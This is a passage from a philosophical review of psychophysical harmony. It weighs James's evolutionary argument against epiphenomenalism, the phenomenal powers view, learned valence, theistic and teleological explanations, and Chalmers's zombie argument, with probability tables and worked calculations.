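To see how this affects James's argument, suppose someone starts out 40% confident in physicalism and 30% confident in each of the other two views. To update these figures, we multiply each one by how probable the evidence would be if that view were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

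| View | Starting confidence | If only epiphenomenalism gives the evidence 1/9 and the others make it certain | If all three give it 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 40% | 54.5% | 40% |
| Interactionism | 30% | 40.9% | 30% |
| Epiphenomenalism | 30% | 4.5% | 30% |

If having effects were enough to guarantee the match, James's argument would lower the probability of epiphenomenalism from 30% to under 5% (third column). Once we allow for inverts, the argument leaves the probabilities unchanged (last column).

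An interactionist could adopt the more specific view that pain causes avoidance and pleasure causes pursuit. An epiphenomenalist could just as well say that pain is a by-product of whatever causes avoidance, and pleasure a by-product of whatever causes pursuit. A physicalist could identify the feelings with those causes. All three specific views make the evidence certain, so the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

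The specific views also start with lower confidence. If our confidence in interactionism is 30% and we split it evenly among nine versions, each starts at about 3.3%. The evidence eliminates eight of them, and the ninth then gets whatever confidence is warranted in interactionism as a whole. Mørch adds that the specific versions are poor explanations because they have to list as many links as they explain, and they immediately raise the question of why those links hold.

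The figure of 1/9 depends on counting three options for each feeling and treating every arrangement as equally likely, and neither choice is obviously right. If pain and pleasure could not both attract or both repel, there would be seven arrangements instead of nine. Mørch is more cautious and says only that inversion seems about as likely as the actual arrangement, which gives the actual one a chance of less than half once the other possibilities are included. The exact figure doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every view, because it then cancels out.

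James's defenders can rescue the argument by showing that the actual arrangement of feelings is more probable under interactionism than under epiphenomenalism. If the probabilities were 1/2 and 1/9, for example, the evidence would favour interactionism by 4.5 to 1. Defenders would need a reason to expect bad feelings to repel, beyond the fact that feelings have effects. Mørch thinks the way pain feels provides such a reason.

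### One coincidence or thirteen

The match can look like a much greater coincidence than 1 in 9. A published calculation, offered as a crude illustration, uses thirteen situations. They include going without food, looking over a cliff edge, touching a hotplate, eating a rich meal and receiving a kindness. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all thirteen would feel the way they do is

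(1/3)¹³ = 1/1,594,323

Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if the situations are independent, and they may not be. One psychophysical law might link every state that produces avoidance with unpleasantness, and another might link every state that produces pursuit with pleasantness. Once selection had made animals avoid cliffs and hotplates and seek out food, all thirteen feelings would then follow. Only two facts would need explaining, and the chance would be back to 1/9. With five independent links, perhaps one each for injury, hunger, fear, social life and sex, it would be 1/243.

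Nobody knows how many psychophysical laws link brain states to feelings. The parabrachial complex in the brainstem responds to many kinds of threat, which suggests that some unpleasant states have a common basis in the brain. But we can't infer the number of laws from a common basis, because even very similar brain states could in principle come under different laws.

The list of situations also leaves out exceptions such as drunkenness, which can feel good and do harm, and a dangerous dose of radiation, which people don't feel. With these two added, thirteen of the fifteen situations would match. The chance of at least thirteen matches is 451/14,348,907, or about 1 in 31,800. This is still very unlikely, but it is about fifty times the original figure.

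None of these numbers supports James's argument, because a small chance counts against a view only if a rival view makes the evidence more likely. *Psychophysical Harmony* gives the example of a coin landing heads fifteen times in a row. The chance of this with a fair coin is 1 in 32,768, but so is the chance of any other particular sequence of fifteen tosses. Fifteen heads makes us suspicious because that result would be far more likely with a trick coin. But if the thirteen situations really are independent, the match is exactly as improbable on the general forms of physicalism and interactionism as it is on epiphenomenalism.

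Robinson raises a similar objection to Corabi's way of describing the evidence. Corabi wanted to replace James's general statement with very detailed ones, such as that a certain type of cut produces a certain type of withdrawal through a certain type of sensation. Robinson replies that neither selection nor any of the three views predicts such details. Once an injury hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, selection puts little further pressure on exactly how it feels. Dividing the match into thousands of details makes it look more surprising without favouring any of the views.

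Physicists sometimes explain why the constants of physics seem finely balanced to allow life by supposing that there are countless universes with different constants. Observers can only find themselves in a universe where life is possible. Mørch points out that this kind of explanation would not work for feelings. Inverts would be alive and conscious, so a universe full of them would have observers too, and we could have been among them.

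### What remains of the argument

Robinson still calls James's argument formidable. To answer it, epiphenomenalists must either explain why harm feels bad or show that their rivals can't explain it either. The case of the inverts shows that their rivals can't. Saad therefore thinks the match between feeling and behaviour is not a special problem for epiphenomenalism, since every view can appeal to laws that produce it.

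This means that the evolution of pain is not, by itself, evidence that the painfulness of pain has effects. It doesn't make epiphenomenalism more likely. James could still be right that feelings have effects, and the experiments on wanting, liking and learning may yet provide better evidence that they do.

Some philosophers think James's argument can be repaired. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (2023) defends it against Popper and Robinson, among others, and concludes that it refutes epiphenomenalism if we also assume that the self has certain causal powers. Mørch's repair instead assumes a power in the feelings themselves. Both repairs add an assumption about why a creature in pain would try to escape it, which selection does not explain.

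## Three explanations of why bad feelings go with avoidance

Natural selection can explain why burns hurt, but only if hurting already goes with avoidance. There are three main kinds of explanation for that link. Pain might cause avoidance because of how it feels, people might learn to dislike whatever sensation comes with injury, or pain and avoidance might go together because it is good that they do.

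### Pain that repels because it feels bad

Mørch holds the phenomenal powers view, on which pain makes a creature try to avoid it simply because it feels bad, and pleasure attracts simply because it feels good. On this view, a feeling that repels because of how it feels could not have attracted instead, whatever the laws of nature had been.

Most causes don't seem to work like this. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that seeing one billiard ball roll towards another isn't enough to tell anyone what will happen when they meet. People learn that by watching balls collide. Mørch thinks pain is different and uses an imaginary case to explain why.

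Maya was born unable to feel pain, and she has grown up so isolated that she doesn't know people avoid it. Then her condition disappears and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks this one experience would let Maya predict, without watching how people in pain behave, that she and anyone else who has the same feeling will always try to avoid it unless they have some other motive.

In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch later changed the case so that Maya doesn't avoid the pain. Maya is so fascinated by experience that she keeps hold of an electrified wire until the current stops. Mørch thinks Maya would still know that the pain would have made her let go if she had been less curious. If so, her prediction can't be a generalization from having once seen pain lead to avoidance.

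Mørch accepts that we can at least seem to imagine pain leading to pursuit by coincidence, or because some law of nature connects them. But she holds that we can't imagine pain making someone seek more of it because of how it feels. She concludes that if pain has effects because of how it feels, it must make us try to avoid it.

This would repair James's argument, because the phenomenal powers view predicts which feelings go with avoidance. If the actual arrangement has a probability of 1/9 under the general forms of the other views and is nearly certain under the phenomenal powers view, the evidence favours the phenomenal powers view by almost 9 to 1.

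Someone could get the same advantage by adding a law that pain repels and another that pleasure attracts. Mørch thinks phenomenal powers explain the match better for two reasons, which she calls generality and ultimacy. The view is general because it has one principle, that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. Once we know the feelings, the particular effects follow. The list of feelings may be as long as the list of laws, but Mørch argues that it isn't an extra assumption, because every theory starts with the knowledge of how pain and pleasure feel.

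On this view, pain repels because it feels bad. The explanation is ultimate because it doesn't raise a further question of the same kind, as a law that pain repels would. Anyone who wonders why a bad feeling repels can see why by paying attention to a toothache. It makes little sense to ask why pain doesn't feel some other way, because a state that felt different wouldn't be pain.

### From trying to doing

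But this view explains only why a creature in pain tries to get away, not why its pain has physical effects that help it do so. *Psychophysical Harmony*, by the philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, points out that we can easily imagine pain having quite different effects. It might put out a candle on the other side of the world, or move particles in the brain in ways that don't help the creature escape.

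Mørch therefore has to add that attempts usually succeed, and suggests that natural selection might explain this. But selection can't explain it alone, for the same reason that it couldn't explain why pain repels. If the laws made every attempt to flee something move an animal closer to it, and every attempt to approach something move the animal away, then an animal that enjoyed burns would try to stay in the fire and end up running out of it. Selection would favour that animal, so harm would come to feel good.

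Mørch also suggests that attempts have powers of their own, which we experience less fully than the power of pain. An attempt to move an arm is directed at moving the arm, so its success seems less arbitrary than a link between pain and a distant candle. This is plausible, but the case for this power is weaker than the case for the power of pain because, as Mørch agrees, we can imagine an attempt failing even when nothing interferes.

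Such powers are also hard to fit into physics. You can't tell how fast a stone will fall from how heavy it feels, and Mørch doubts that any physical quality reveals its effects as pain does. If so, physics can't fully describe pain. Mørch favours a view on which physics describes what matter does but not what matter is in itself, which may be experience or something similar. Pain could then move a body without breaking any physical law. This avoids the main problem with interactionism, but it means accepting that some form of experience, or something close to it, exists throughout nature.

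### Liked pain and rewired brains

The evolutionary psychologist Brendan Zietsch rejects phenomenal powers. In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (2024), he first objects to the story of Maya. A nail through the foot makes us think of injury, so we may be imagining our dislike of the damage rather than of the feeling. We have also associated pain with injury since before we can remember, and those associations remain even when we are told that Maya has none.

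In 2015 a team at University College London reported a real case a little like Maya's. They gave naloxone, a drug that blocks the effects of the body's own painkillers, to a 39-year-old woman with the SCN9A form of pain insensitivity. She felt pain from heat for the first time in her life. But the experiment tested only whether heat could hurt her. It didn't test whether a single experience would teach her what people do about pain, and she had always lived among people who avoid it.

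Mørch replies that even very strong associations don't stop people from imagining the alternative. Babies seem to expect that one object can move another only by touching it, yet adults can easily imagine a push from a distance. People also take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless, so they must dislike more than the danger. The painkiller example is good evidence against the idea that people mind only the injury, but it doesn't rule out a learned dislike of the sensation itself, which could continue after the person knows there is no danger.

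Zietsch also reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek to produce pain. He enjoys the pain more or less up to the point where it would damage the cheek, and says he isn't doing it for some other pleasure. Psychologists call the enjoyment of such safe discomforts benign masochism. If anyone seeks pain because of how it feels, the phenomenal powers view is false.

The view allows people to seek pain for other reasons. Mørch's examples are cleaning a wound to prevent worse pain and religious rituals in which pain has a meaning. Sexual masochists like particular pains in particular settings, and the pain may release the body's own opioids, so they are probably seeking the pleasure that comes with it. That explanation doesn't fit Zietsch's description of his own case. Mørch could say that Zietsch has overlooked a faint pleasure, but people can usually tell whether they enjoy something.

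A better reply draws on Mørch's account of pain asymbolia, in which people report pain that doesn't bother them. Mørch thinks ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that only the unpleasant part repels. Flavour similarly seems to be one thing but combines taste and smell, and someone with a blocked nose may still say that their food has a flavour. On this account, asymbolic patients feel only the sensory part, and much the same may be true of someone who gently bites their cheek.

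Some evidence suggests that the unpleasant part of pain can also occur alone. In a case published in 1999, a stroke patient felt something clearly unpleasant when researchers heated his hand with a laser. He couldn't say what kind of sensation it was, and could place it only somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder.

Zietsch anticipates part of this reply and warns that the view becomes empty if "pain" means a sensation that people dislike and avoid. To avoid this, Mørch has to identify unpleasantness by how it feels rather than by what it does. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible, because they think a feeling is unpleasant only in the sense that the person having it wants it to stop. Mørch thinks this reverses the explanation, since we seem to want pain to stop because it feels bad. Most people would probably agree with her about a toothache, but the strength of the phenomenal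 powers view depends on whether she is right.

Zietsch next objects that there are too many ways to avoid pain. Someone with a scalded hand can pull it out of the water or turn off the tap, and someone with a headache can take a pill or think about something else. Zietsch argues that pain can't make all of these actions necessary, since many exclude each other, or just one of them, since turning off a tap does nothing for a stubbed toe. The choice depends on what the person believes and what is within reach.

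Mørch can answer that pain produces an attempt to avoid it and that beliefs determine what form the attempt takes. Someone who has tried everything for a headache may give up, because people can't try to do what they think is impossible. Pain still causes the attempt even if it needs suitable beliefs to do so, much as a spark causes a fire that also needs oxygen.

Mørch's account may need more than beliefs. In *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, John Wright argues that it is unsatisfactory unless the self has causal powers too. This fits the example of the scalded hand, where it is natural to say the pain gives the person a motive and the person then decides what to do. But it adds a second unexplained power and is harder to apply to a fish or a crab, which may feel pain without having much of a self.

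Finally, Zietsch imagines a scientist who rewires a brain so that activity in its pain areas leads to some action other than avoidance. He compares this with his dislike of raw tomato. The taste seems bound to repel him, but he readily accepts that he would love it if his brain were wired differently. Mørch has told him that a brain can't be rewired so that the same pain leads to an attempt to do something other than avoid it.

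To defend this, a supporter of phenomenal powers would have to say that the rewiring changes how the pain feels, or that some other cause overrides it. The first answer is awkward if the scientist has changed only the connections leading out of the pain areas and left the activity inside them alone. But nobody knows whether the brain activity that makes pain unpleasant is separate from the activity that starts avoidance. If they overlap, the scientist couldn't change one without changing the other. The objection shows what the view rules out, but no experiment has yet shown the view to be wrong.

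### Learning to dislike a sensation

Zietsch's own explanation is that sensations are at first neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A burn sets off inborn processes that detect the danger and pull the hand away, and some sensation happens to accompany them. Because the sensation and the harm repeatedly occur together, the brain learns to interpret the sensation as bad. The sensation then feels unpleasant, and the person avoids it.

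The sensation works like the red light in a standard learning experiment. If an animal gets an electric shock whenever the light comes on, it begins to avoid the light. Human volunteers similarly come to dislike neutral things that experimenters pair with unpleasant ones. Unlike the light, which a person perceives through the eyes, the sensation is something the person is aware of directly.

This would make the match between harm and unpleasantness unsurprising. Suppose the psychophysical laws had paired injury with some other sensation, perhaps the one we now get from seeing green. We would have learned to hate that sensation because it accompanied injury. Zietsch even allows that the same injury might produce different raw sensations in different people.

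The theory also explains why some feelings have a fixed valence and others don't. A fluttering stomach is unpleasant before a speech we haven't prepared, but can be pleasant before a date. Zietsch thinks this is because the sensation comes before both good and bad events, whereas pain nearly always comes with harm and seeing green comes with nothing in particular. He also asks us to press a fingernail into a palm until it hurts slightly, then imagine the same sensation in an eyeball. It would be much worse there, which suggests that unpleasantness depends partly on what we take a sensation to mean. But a pain in the eye would also frighten us, and the fear could explain why the experience is worse.

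Animal experiments show that learning can greatly change reactions to pain. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, Maria Erofeeva gave dogs an electric shock before each meal. In time the dogs salivated at the shock and stopped struggling. The method failed when she shocked skin lying directly over bone, so some pains seem to resist such learning. Even the dogs that stopped struggling may still have disliked the shock but put up with it for the food.

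### What newborn babies show

Babies' reactions in the first hours of life can test whether they have to learn that sensations are bad. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet, sour and bitter liquid on the tongues of newborns, some of whom hadn't yet had their first feed. The sweet drops relaxed their faces, and the bitter ones made them gape. In 1988 Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster found similar differences in babies who were two hours old. Newborns also cry and screw up their eyes when a nurse pricks their heel for a blood test.

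These babies had almost no chance to learn that bitter things can be poisonous or that sharp things can injure them. But Zietsch holds that selection built in certain responses to threats, so a baby could gape at a bitter taste before learning to dislike it. He also notes that learning seems to begin before birth. In one study, newborns whose mothers had eaten aniseed late in pregnancy were attracted to its smell, while other newborns were indifferent to it or turned away.

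Learning in the womb can explain a liking for aniseed better than it can explain pain. A fetus tastes what its mother eats, but it is seldom injured or poisoned, so it has little harm to associate with pain or bitterness. Zietsch would therefore have to accept either that a baby's first heel prick makes it cry without feeling bad, or that the baby learns the association during the prick itself, since a single pairing is sometimes enough. It is hard to believe that the prick doesn't feel bad, though crying alone can't prove that it does. If the baby learns during the prick, the theory is very difficult to test.

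Brain scans offer some weak evidence that newborns feel a prick but haven't learned to mind it. In 2015 Rebeccah Slater's team at Oxford gave ten newborns a light prick on the foot and found activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults. They found none in the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex, which both help to assign value to things. The evidence is weak because a scan of ten babies could easily miss activity in small regions, and some of the 18 regions are also involved in how unpleasant pain is for adults.

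### Does "interpreted as bad" assume the answer?

The explanation would be circular if the brain had to know that a sensation felt bad before it could interpret it as bad. Zietsch prevents this by using "bad" to mean "to be avoided". Selection determines what an animal first avoids, and learning adds other things. Honeybees, for example, avoid some things by instinct and learn to avoid whatever goes with them, without needing any idea of harm.

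It isn't clear why interpreting a sensation as bad should make it feel unpleasant. Zietsch treats this interpretation as an unconscious process, and says that a person can interpret a virus as bad without feeling bad. We can imagine a creature that finds the sensation of a burn delightful even though its brain classes the sensation as something to avoid. This creature would be another pain-pleasure invert, and learning would not have prevented it.

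Zietsch answers that "unpleasant" just means that one interprets one's own sensation as bad. If so, the delighted creature is impossible by definition. But this explanation of why avoidance goes with unpleasantness then depends mostly on the definition and hardly on learning, because a sensation that the brain classed as bad from birth would be just as unpleasant as one it had learned to class as bad. The evidence from newborns therefore casts doubt on the claim about learning, but not on this explanation.

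An advantage of the learning theory is that it requires no new view of matter. Zietsch thinks it is compatible with physicalism and interactionism but not with epiphenomenalism, because the brain can learn about a sensation only if the sensation affects it.

### The argument for a creator

Cutter and Crummett think the match between bad feelings and avoidance is evidence for God. They use the philosopher Adam Pautz's definition of normative harmony. Each experience gives a person reasons to do certain things, and there is normative harmony if the brain state that goes with the experience tends to make the person do them. For example, pain from a hot stove gives a person a reason to pull their hand away, and the brain state that goes with the pain makes them do it.

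The definition also covers perception. When a ball comes towards someone, a brain state makes them cup their hands, and they see something round. They might have seen a triangle or flickering static while their hands did the same thing. Saad illustrates how special this match is by imagining that two people picked at random swap experiences while their bodies carry on as before. Very little of what they did would make sense given what they felt.

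What people say about their experiences also tends to be true. Cutter and Crummett compare this with a machine that prints "LOUD" just before it makes a loud noise and "RISING" just before a rising one. A single mechanism could explain why each word always comes with the same sound, but not why the words describe the sounds. Likewise, a shared cause in the brain could explain why pain always comes with the words "that hurts", but not why the words are true.

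Their argument has the following steps.

1. Of all the psychophysical laws we can conceive of, very few would produce harmony. The simplest laws wouldn't. One might give every physical state the same experience of a buzzing noise.
2. If the universe has no purpose, there is no reason to expect harmonious laws rather than others.
3. Harmony is valuable, because it lets creatures act for reasons and understand their surroundings. A good creator would have some reason to bring it about.
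4. Harmony is therefore much more likely if there is a creator, so it is evidence for one.

As an illustration, Cutter and Crummett suppose that atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism and that harmony is 50 times as likely if theism is true. They multiply the starting odds by 50:

odds of theism afterwards = 1/10 × 50 = 5 to 1, or about 83%

| Starting odds of theism | How many times likelier harmony is under theism | Probability of theism afterwards |
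|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Cutter and Crummett consider 50 a very conservative figure for how many times more likely harmony is under theism than under atheism. But harmony can't be more than 100% likely under theism, so a figure of 50 requires it to be at most 2% likely under atheism. If we consider only pain and pleasure and use the earlier estimate of 1/9 for harmony's likelihood under atheism, the figure can't be more than 9. Cutter and Crummett can justify a higher figure only by counting perception, speech and other kinds of harmony as separate coincidences.

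The figure also falls if atheists have a good explanation of harmony. Suppose that an atheist gives the phenomenal powers view a 5% chance of being true, and that harmony would be certain if it were. Harmony then has at least a 5% chance under atheism, so it can be at most 20 times as likely under theism. If the odds of theism start at 1 to 10, its probability rises to no more than 67%. Treating harmony as certain is generous to the phenomenal powers view, which doesn't explain why attempts succeed and may not explain harmony in perception. Still, the argument for a creator depends on how good the other explanations are.

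### Is pain bad only because of what it does?

Someone could resist the argument by denying that anything is good or bad, since there would then be no normative harmony to explain. Cutter and Crummett reply that it is about as obvious as anything in philosophy that agony is bad. Saad adds that people who deny all values would still have to explain some striking facts, such as why people's reports of their pains tend to reflect how intense the pains are.

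A more promising reply is that pain is bad only because of its role in behaviour. If we have a reason to avoid pain only because it makes us avoid it, then the reason and the behaviour must match. On this view, a state that made us seek it would be good, whatever it felt like.

Cutter and Crummett object to both ways of understanding the role that makes pain bad. If the role involves another feeling, such as a felt dislike of the pain, we still have to explain why felt dislike goes with avoidance. The role might instead involve only physical causes and behaviour. Against this, they imagine a mind with no body whose experience is exactly like that of someone under torture. Its pain causes no behaviour, yet the experience seems obviously terrible for it. If so, something other than its physical role makes pain bad.

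This answer also applies to Zietsch, who says a sensation is unpleasant because an unconscious process interprets it as something to avoid. The bodiless mind has no brain, so it has no such process, but it seems to suffer.

A naturalist can reply that nobody knows whether a mind without a body could have such an experience, and that our intuitions about it come from pains that did have a role. Cases of asymbolia partly support this reply. These patients' pain has lost its usual role, and they don't seem to suffer from it. But it may also have lost its unpleasant feel, so they don't show that an agonising feeling could be harmless. Accepting the reply means rejecting a strong intuition about the bodiless mind, though that intuition hardly settles the matter.

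Physicalists may say instead that pain is the very state that produces avoidance, and that no creator could have changed this. Cutter and Crummett compare someone who holds this view with a traveller who is fairly sure that nobody could move the boulders on a certain island, but then lands and finds them in a ring like Stonehenge. The traveller should conclude that people moved the boulders after all. Likewise, they argue, harmony should make a moderately confident physicalist doubt physicalism. The comparison works only if a creator is a reasonably likely explanation to begin with. Everyone knows that people arrange stones, but the dispute here is about whether anyone arranges laws of nature.

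### Suffering and mismatches

Many philosophers who accept that harmony is puzzling still reject God as the explanation because there is so much suffering. Pautz asks why the evidence doesn't equally support a creator who loves suffering, or one who loves cheese. Cutter and Crummett reply that a creator who knew everything would know what was worth creating and would have a reason to create it, whereas a special interest in cheese would be arbitrary.

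A good creator would explain why feelings match behaviour, but not why so many feelings are bad. Such a creator could have guided animals just as well by making injury pleasant, but less pleasant than safety. The reward functions in Singh and colleagues' experiments show how this could work, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Feelings would still match behaviour, because a creature has good reason to prefer the more pleasant of two states.

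*A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) argues that the world is also much less harmonious than Cutter and Crummett think. One likely example is craving a drug that one no longer enjoys. Another is chronic pain, at least when it gives someone a strong reason to escape and nothing they do helps. These cases weaken the evidence but don't remove it, because most pains and pleasures still match what people do.

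The critique also raises a "revenge problem": theism may face a version of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. A creator would need a mind in which knowledge leads to sensible decisions and decisions have the intended results, which is itself a kind of harmony. Theists can say that God's nature is necessary or very simple. But Mørch's reply to physicalists applies here too, since calling something necessary doesn't give us a reason to have expected it.

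### Purpose without a creator

Thomas Nagel proposed in 2012 that nature might have purposes without a designer. On this view, sometimes called natural teleology, some basic laws favour outcomes such as conscious life because those outcomes have value. Cutter and Crummett treat such views as related to theism and don't argue against them. They think that harmony may support these views and theism equally well.

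Saad has described one possible law of this kind, under which an experience would cause, within certain limits, whichever physical state was the most appropriate response to it. Pain would cause avoidance because pain gives a creature a reason for avoidance. Cutter and Crummett point out that a law could also work in the other direction, with each brain state producing the experience that best suited what that state did. This second law would leave ordinary physics unchanged, while Saad's would require experiences to affect the brain in ways that physics doesn't predict.

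In Scientific American, Philip Goff calls the appeal to God "a bit of an overreaction" but agrees that harmony needs a radical explanation. He suggests laws that work from the future to the present, so that what happens now depends partly on what would bring the world closer to a goal, which could be agreement between consciousness and behaviour.

Goff has also defended panagentialism, the view that a simple kind of agency is a basic feature of matter. On this view, even particles would have very simple experiences and respond to them sensibly. Creatures made of such matter could then respond sensibly to much richer experiences. This is close to the phenomenal powers view, because both treat the response to experience as a basic part of nature. Mørch distinguishes the two views because Goff's agents respond to reasons, which may involve free will, while pain can move a creature to act without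 any reasoning.

A law that makes feelings fit behaviour may only restate the fact it is meant to explain. It would be a better explanation if it covered many kinds of experience with one principle, as Saad's does, or if it predicted something not yet observed. Neither Saad nor Goff has a law precise enough to make such a prediction. It is also unclear how a law could specify which response is appropriate, since a creature's best response to a pain often depends on what else is happening.

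Saad has more recently explored a way to make harmony less surprising without explaining it. If conscious subjects exist throughout nature, most of them are probably nothing like animals, and most of their experiences don't match what they do. Harmony in animals would then be a small exception in a largely disharmonious universe, just as a sonnet typed by a monkey is less surprising if a vast number of monkeys are typing. This doesn't explain why we belong to the exception, since subjects with inverted experiences would be observers too.

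### What each explanation has to assume

| Explanation | Why harm feels bad | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal powers | Bad feelings repel by nature, so selection connects them with harm | Attempts usually lead to the right movements | A person who has an unpleasant feeling, could try to end it, has no reason to keep it and still doesn't try |
| Learned valence | The brain learns to dislike the sensation that accompanies harm | Classing a sensation as "to be avoided" makes it unpleasant | Unpleasant feelings in babies that haven't had a chance to learn |
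| A creator | The creator chose laws that make feelings fit behaviour | A good creator is reasonably likely, despite suffering | Widespread mismatch between feelings and behaviour |
| Purposive laws | Basic laws favour responses that make sense | Value or reasons can affect what happens | For laws that act on the brain, a complete explanation of behaviour by ordinary physics |

Phenomenal powers give the most direct answer to why bad feelings go with avoidance, because they explain the avoidance by the badness of the feeling itself. The learning theory is easier to investigate and probably explains part of how people come to like and dislike particular sensations, but it accounts for unpleasantness only by relying on a definition that its critics don't accept. The arguments from purpose cover more kinds of harmony than the other two, but they require much larger assumptions about the universe.

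These explanations all concern creatures that already have feelings. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why any creatures have feelings at all. A psychophysical law could have linked pain to an arrangement of matter that never occurs, and then nobody would have felt pain. Schmid argues that several solutions to the puzzle about harmony face new difficulties when extended to this question.

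## What evolution can and cannot say about the hard problem

The hard problem, in its most general form, is why any creature has feelings. Chalmers argues that no account of what feelings do could solve it, and evolutionary theory explains traits largely by what they do.

Chalmers uses "function" to mean any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not selection favoured it. A complete account of the hormones and neurons behind hunger would explain why someone who has missed lunch heads for the kitchen and says they are starving, but Chalmers claims it would leave open why they feel anything.

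He expects the same of any future physical theory. Physics describes how things are arranged and how they change, and from such facts we can derive only further facts about arrangement and change. Those facts are enough to explain digestion, which consists of changes in food and tissue, but they can't fully explain hunger if hunger also has a feel.

### A hungry zombie

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagines a zombie twin, a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself. Chalmers looks out at the trees, enjoys a chocolate bar and feels a dull ache in his shoulder. The twin's brain responds to the trees, the chocolate and the shoulder exactly as his does, but the twin has no experience at all.

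A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. Without food, it would have an empty stomach and active hunger neurons. It would snap at its family, look for food and say the first bite was wonderful. It would live as long as its conscious twin and leave as many children, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. Chalmers concludes that evolution alone can't explain why conscious creatures evolved instead of zombies.

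David Chalmers doesn't believe zombies exist, and thinks a real physical copy of him would probably be conscious. He claims only that the description of such a copy without consciousness contains no contradiction. He compares it with a mile-high unicycle, which nobody will ever build but which nothing in the idea of a unicycle rules out. Anyone who thinks otherwise should be able to say where the contradiction lies.

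To support this, Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of a large country each do the job of one neuron, signal to each other by radio, and together control a robot body. Many people doubt that this system would feel anything. Chalmers suspects that it would, but he thinks the doubt is coherent, so a system's organization doesn't logically guarantee that it feels anything. He sees nothing in the chemistry of neurons that would guarantee it either.

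People can miss a contradiction, though. Chalmers himself gives the example of someone who thinks they can imagine Fermat's last theorem being false because they can picture mathematicians announcing a counterexample. Since the theorem is true, they have really pictured mathematicians making a mistake. The theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, which suggests that failing to spot a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one. Chalmers can answer that nobody has given even a rough idea of where the contradiction in a zombie might be without defining experience as a function.

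He uses zombies to argue against materialism, his word for physicalism, as follows.

1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours but without those experiences is logically possible.
3. The existence of experience is therefore a further fact, over and above the physical facts.
4. So materialism is false.

Many physicalists reject the second step because they think we can conceive of things that aren't possible. Chalmers replies that the limit on evolutionary explanation doesn't depend on that step. If someone can learn the whole physical history of hunger and still coherently imagine that everyone in it was a zombie, then that history doesn't explain why people feel hungry.

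### The questions evolution does answer

The philosopher Jonathan Tsou thinks Chalmers treats several questions as one. In *Origins of the Qualitative Aspects of Consciousness* (2013), Tsou separates the question of how experience arises from the brain from the question of why it does. He agrees that the how-question is mysterious and thinks science can't answer it. He splits the why-question into why neural states come with any experience at all and why a particular neural state, such as the one involved in pain, comes with an experience.

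Tsou argues that if Chalmers is asking the general question, the answer is just that humans evolved certain sense organs and a certain nervous system, and science has no duty to find anything deeper. He compares asking for more to learning how human eyes respond to the light from the sky and still demanding to know why the sky is blue. If Chalmers is asking about particular states, Tsou argues that evolutionary biology can explain them case by case.

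Evolutionary explanations differ from one experience to another. Tsou follows James in saying that pain hurts because hurting helped animals avoid injury. He traces the human experience of red to primates that evolved a third type of colour receptor about 30 million years ago, probably because it helped them find ripe fruit. He also cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who argued in 2005 that the female orgasm is a by-product of the male orgasm. The male orgasm promotes reproduction, and the penis and clitoris develop from the same tissue in the embryo. Other experiences might result from chance, or might have begun as by-products and become useful later.

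If certain nerves and brain activity give men pleasure, Lloyd's appeal to men's and women's shared development can explain why women feel it too. But it assumes that those nerves and brain activity give anyone pleasure. Similarly, fruit-eating explains why primates can tell red from green, but their zombie twins could do that without experiencing color. The explanation of pain relies on James's argument, so it assumes that bad feelings go with avoidance.

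Tsou allows that some other experience could have accompanied the brain state we have in pain. He calls it a contingent evolutionary fact that pain accompanies it, and thinks that asking why demands too much of an explanation. But evolution changes brains, and no mutation can change which experience goes with a given brain state. Chalmers points out that an exact copy of his body would have been just as conscious if it had somehow formed a million years earlier. Whatever connects brains with experiences was the same then as now, so the history of life can't explain the connection.

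Tsou and Chalmers disagree less than this suggests. Tsou says at the outset that he isn't addressing the hard problem on its own terms. He reports that Chalmers told him he wanted a causal explanation of how the brain produces experience, a question Tsou leaves aside. They still dispute whether a theory of consciousness is incomplete without an answer to that question.

### Would a function for feeling rule out zombies?

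More boldly, Fitch and colleagues argue that if experience has even one function that nothing else can perform, then a creature without experience couldn't perform it, and the intuition behind zombies is false. For example, if the painfulness of a burn is necessary for learning to avoid the stove, a zombie might pull its hand away and say "ouch", but it wouldn't learn to keep away.

Chalmers's zombie has every neural connection that its conscious twin has, including the ones that change when someone learns from a burn, so it would keep away from the stove. A creature that says "ouch" and learns nothing is therefore not a zombie in his sense. It is more like a patient with pain asymbolia, whose brain differs from other people's.

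A unique function for feeling would also be compatible with dualism. On an interactionist view, the nonphysical painfulness of a burn makes certain neurons fire. Without the pain, those neurons wouldn't fire under the laws of our world, and the person would behave differently. Pain would then be nonphysical and still have a function that nothing else performed. Discovering such a function would refute epiphenomenalism and show that zombies can't exist under the laws of our world. Chalmers already thinks they probably can't, and his argument requires only that we can coherently describe them.

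Fitch and colleagues accept that believers in philosophical zombies could accuse them of begging the question. The charge has some merit, because to show that a function belongs to experience alone, researchers would have to remove a feeling while leaving all the neural activity in place, and nobody knows how to do that.

The zombie thought experiment can't prove that feelings have no function. It stipulates that the zombie, which has no feelings, behaves like its conscious twin. Anyone who concludes from this that feelings don't affect behaviour in the real world has assumed what they set out to prove.

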